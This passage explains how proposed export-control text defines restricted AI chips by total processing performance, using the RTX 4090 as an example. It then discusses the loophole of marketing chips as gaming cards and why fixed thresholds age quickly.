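The June text starts with capability, since it uses the existing export control categories. Under the thresholds set in October 2023, one category covered chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, can perform about 660 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 660 × 8, or about 5,280, which is above the threshold.

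The text then adds a test of intended use by excluding products "not designed or marketed" for data centers. This would exempt the RTX 4090 and spare people who only want to play games. But marketing is as easy to change for chips as it was for televisions sold as monitors. A company could sell a powerful chip as a graphics card, and buyers could put thousands of them in a data center. The text partly addresses this by covering "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", and Commerce would have to keep revising the definition.

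A fixed performance threshold can also go out of date. Rules that named television channels did not have this problem, because channels stayed on the same frequencies for decades. Chips improve quickly, and programmers find ways to do the same work with less computing power. A threshold that covers only the most advanced chips today may cover ordinary ones in a few years, while chips just below it become capable of more. Raising the threshold would keep the rule narrow but exempt chips that can do what originally worried Congress.
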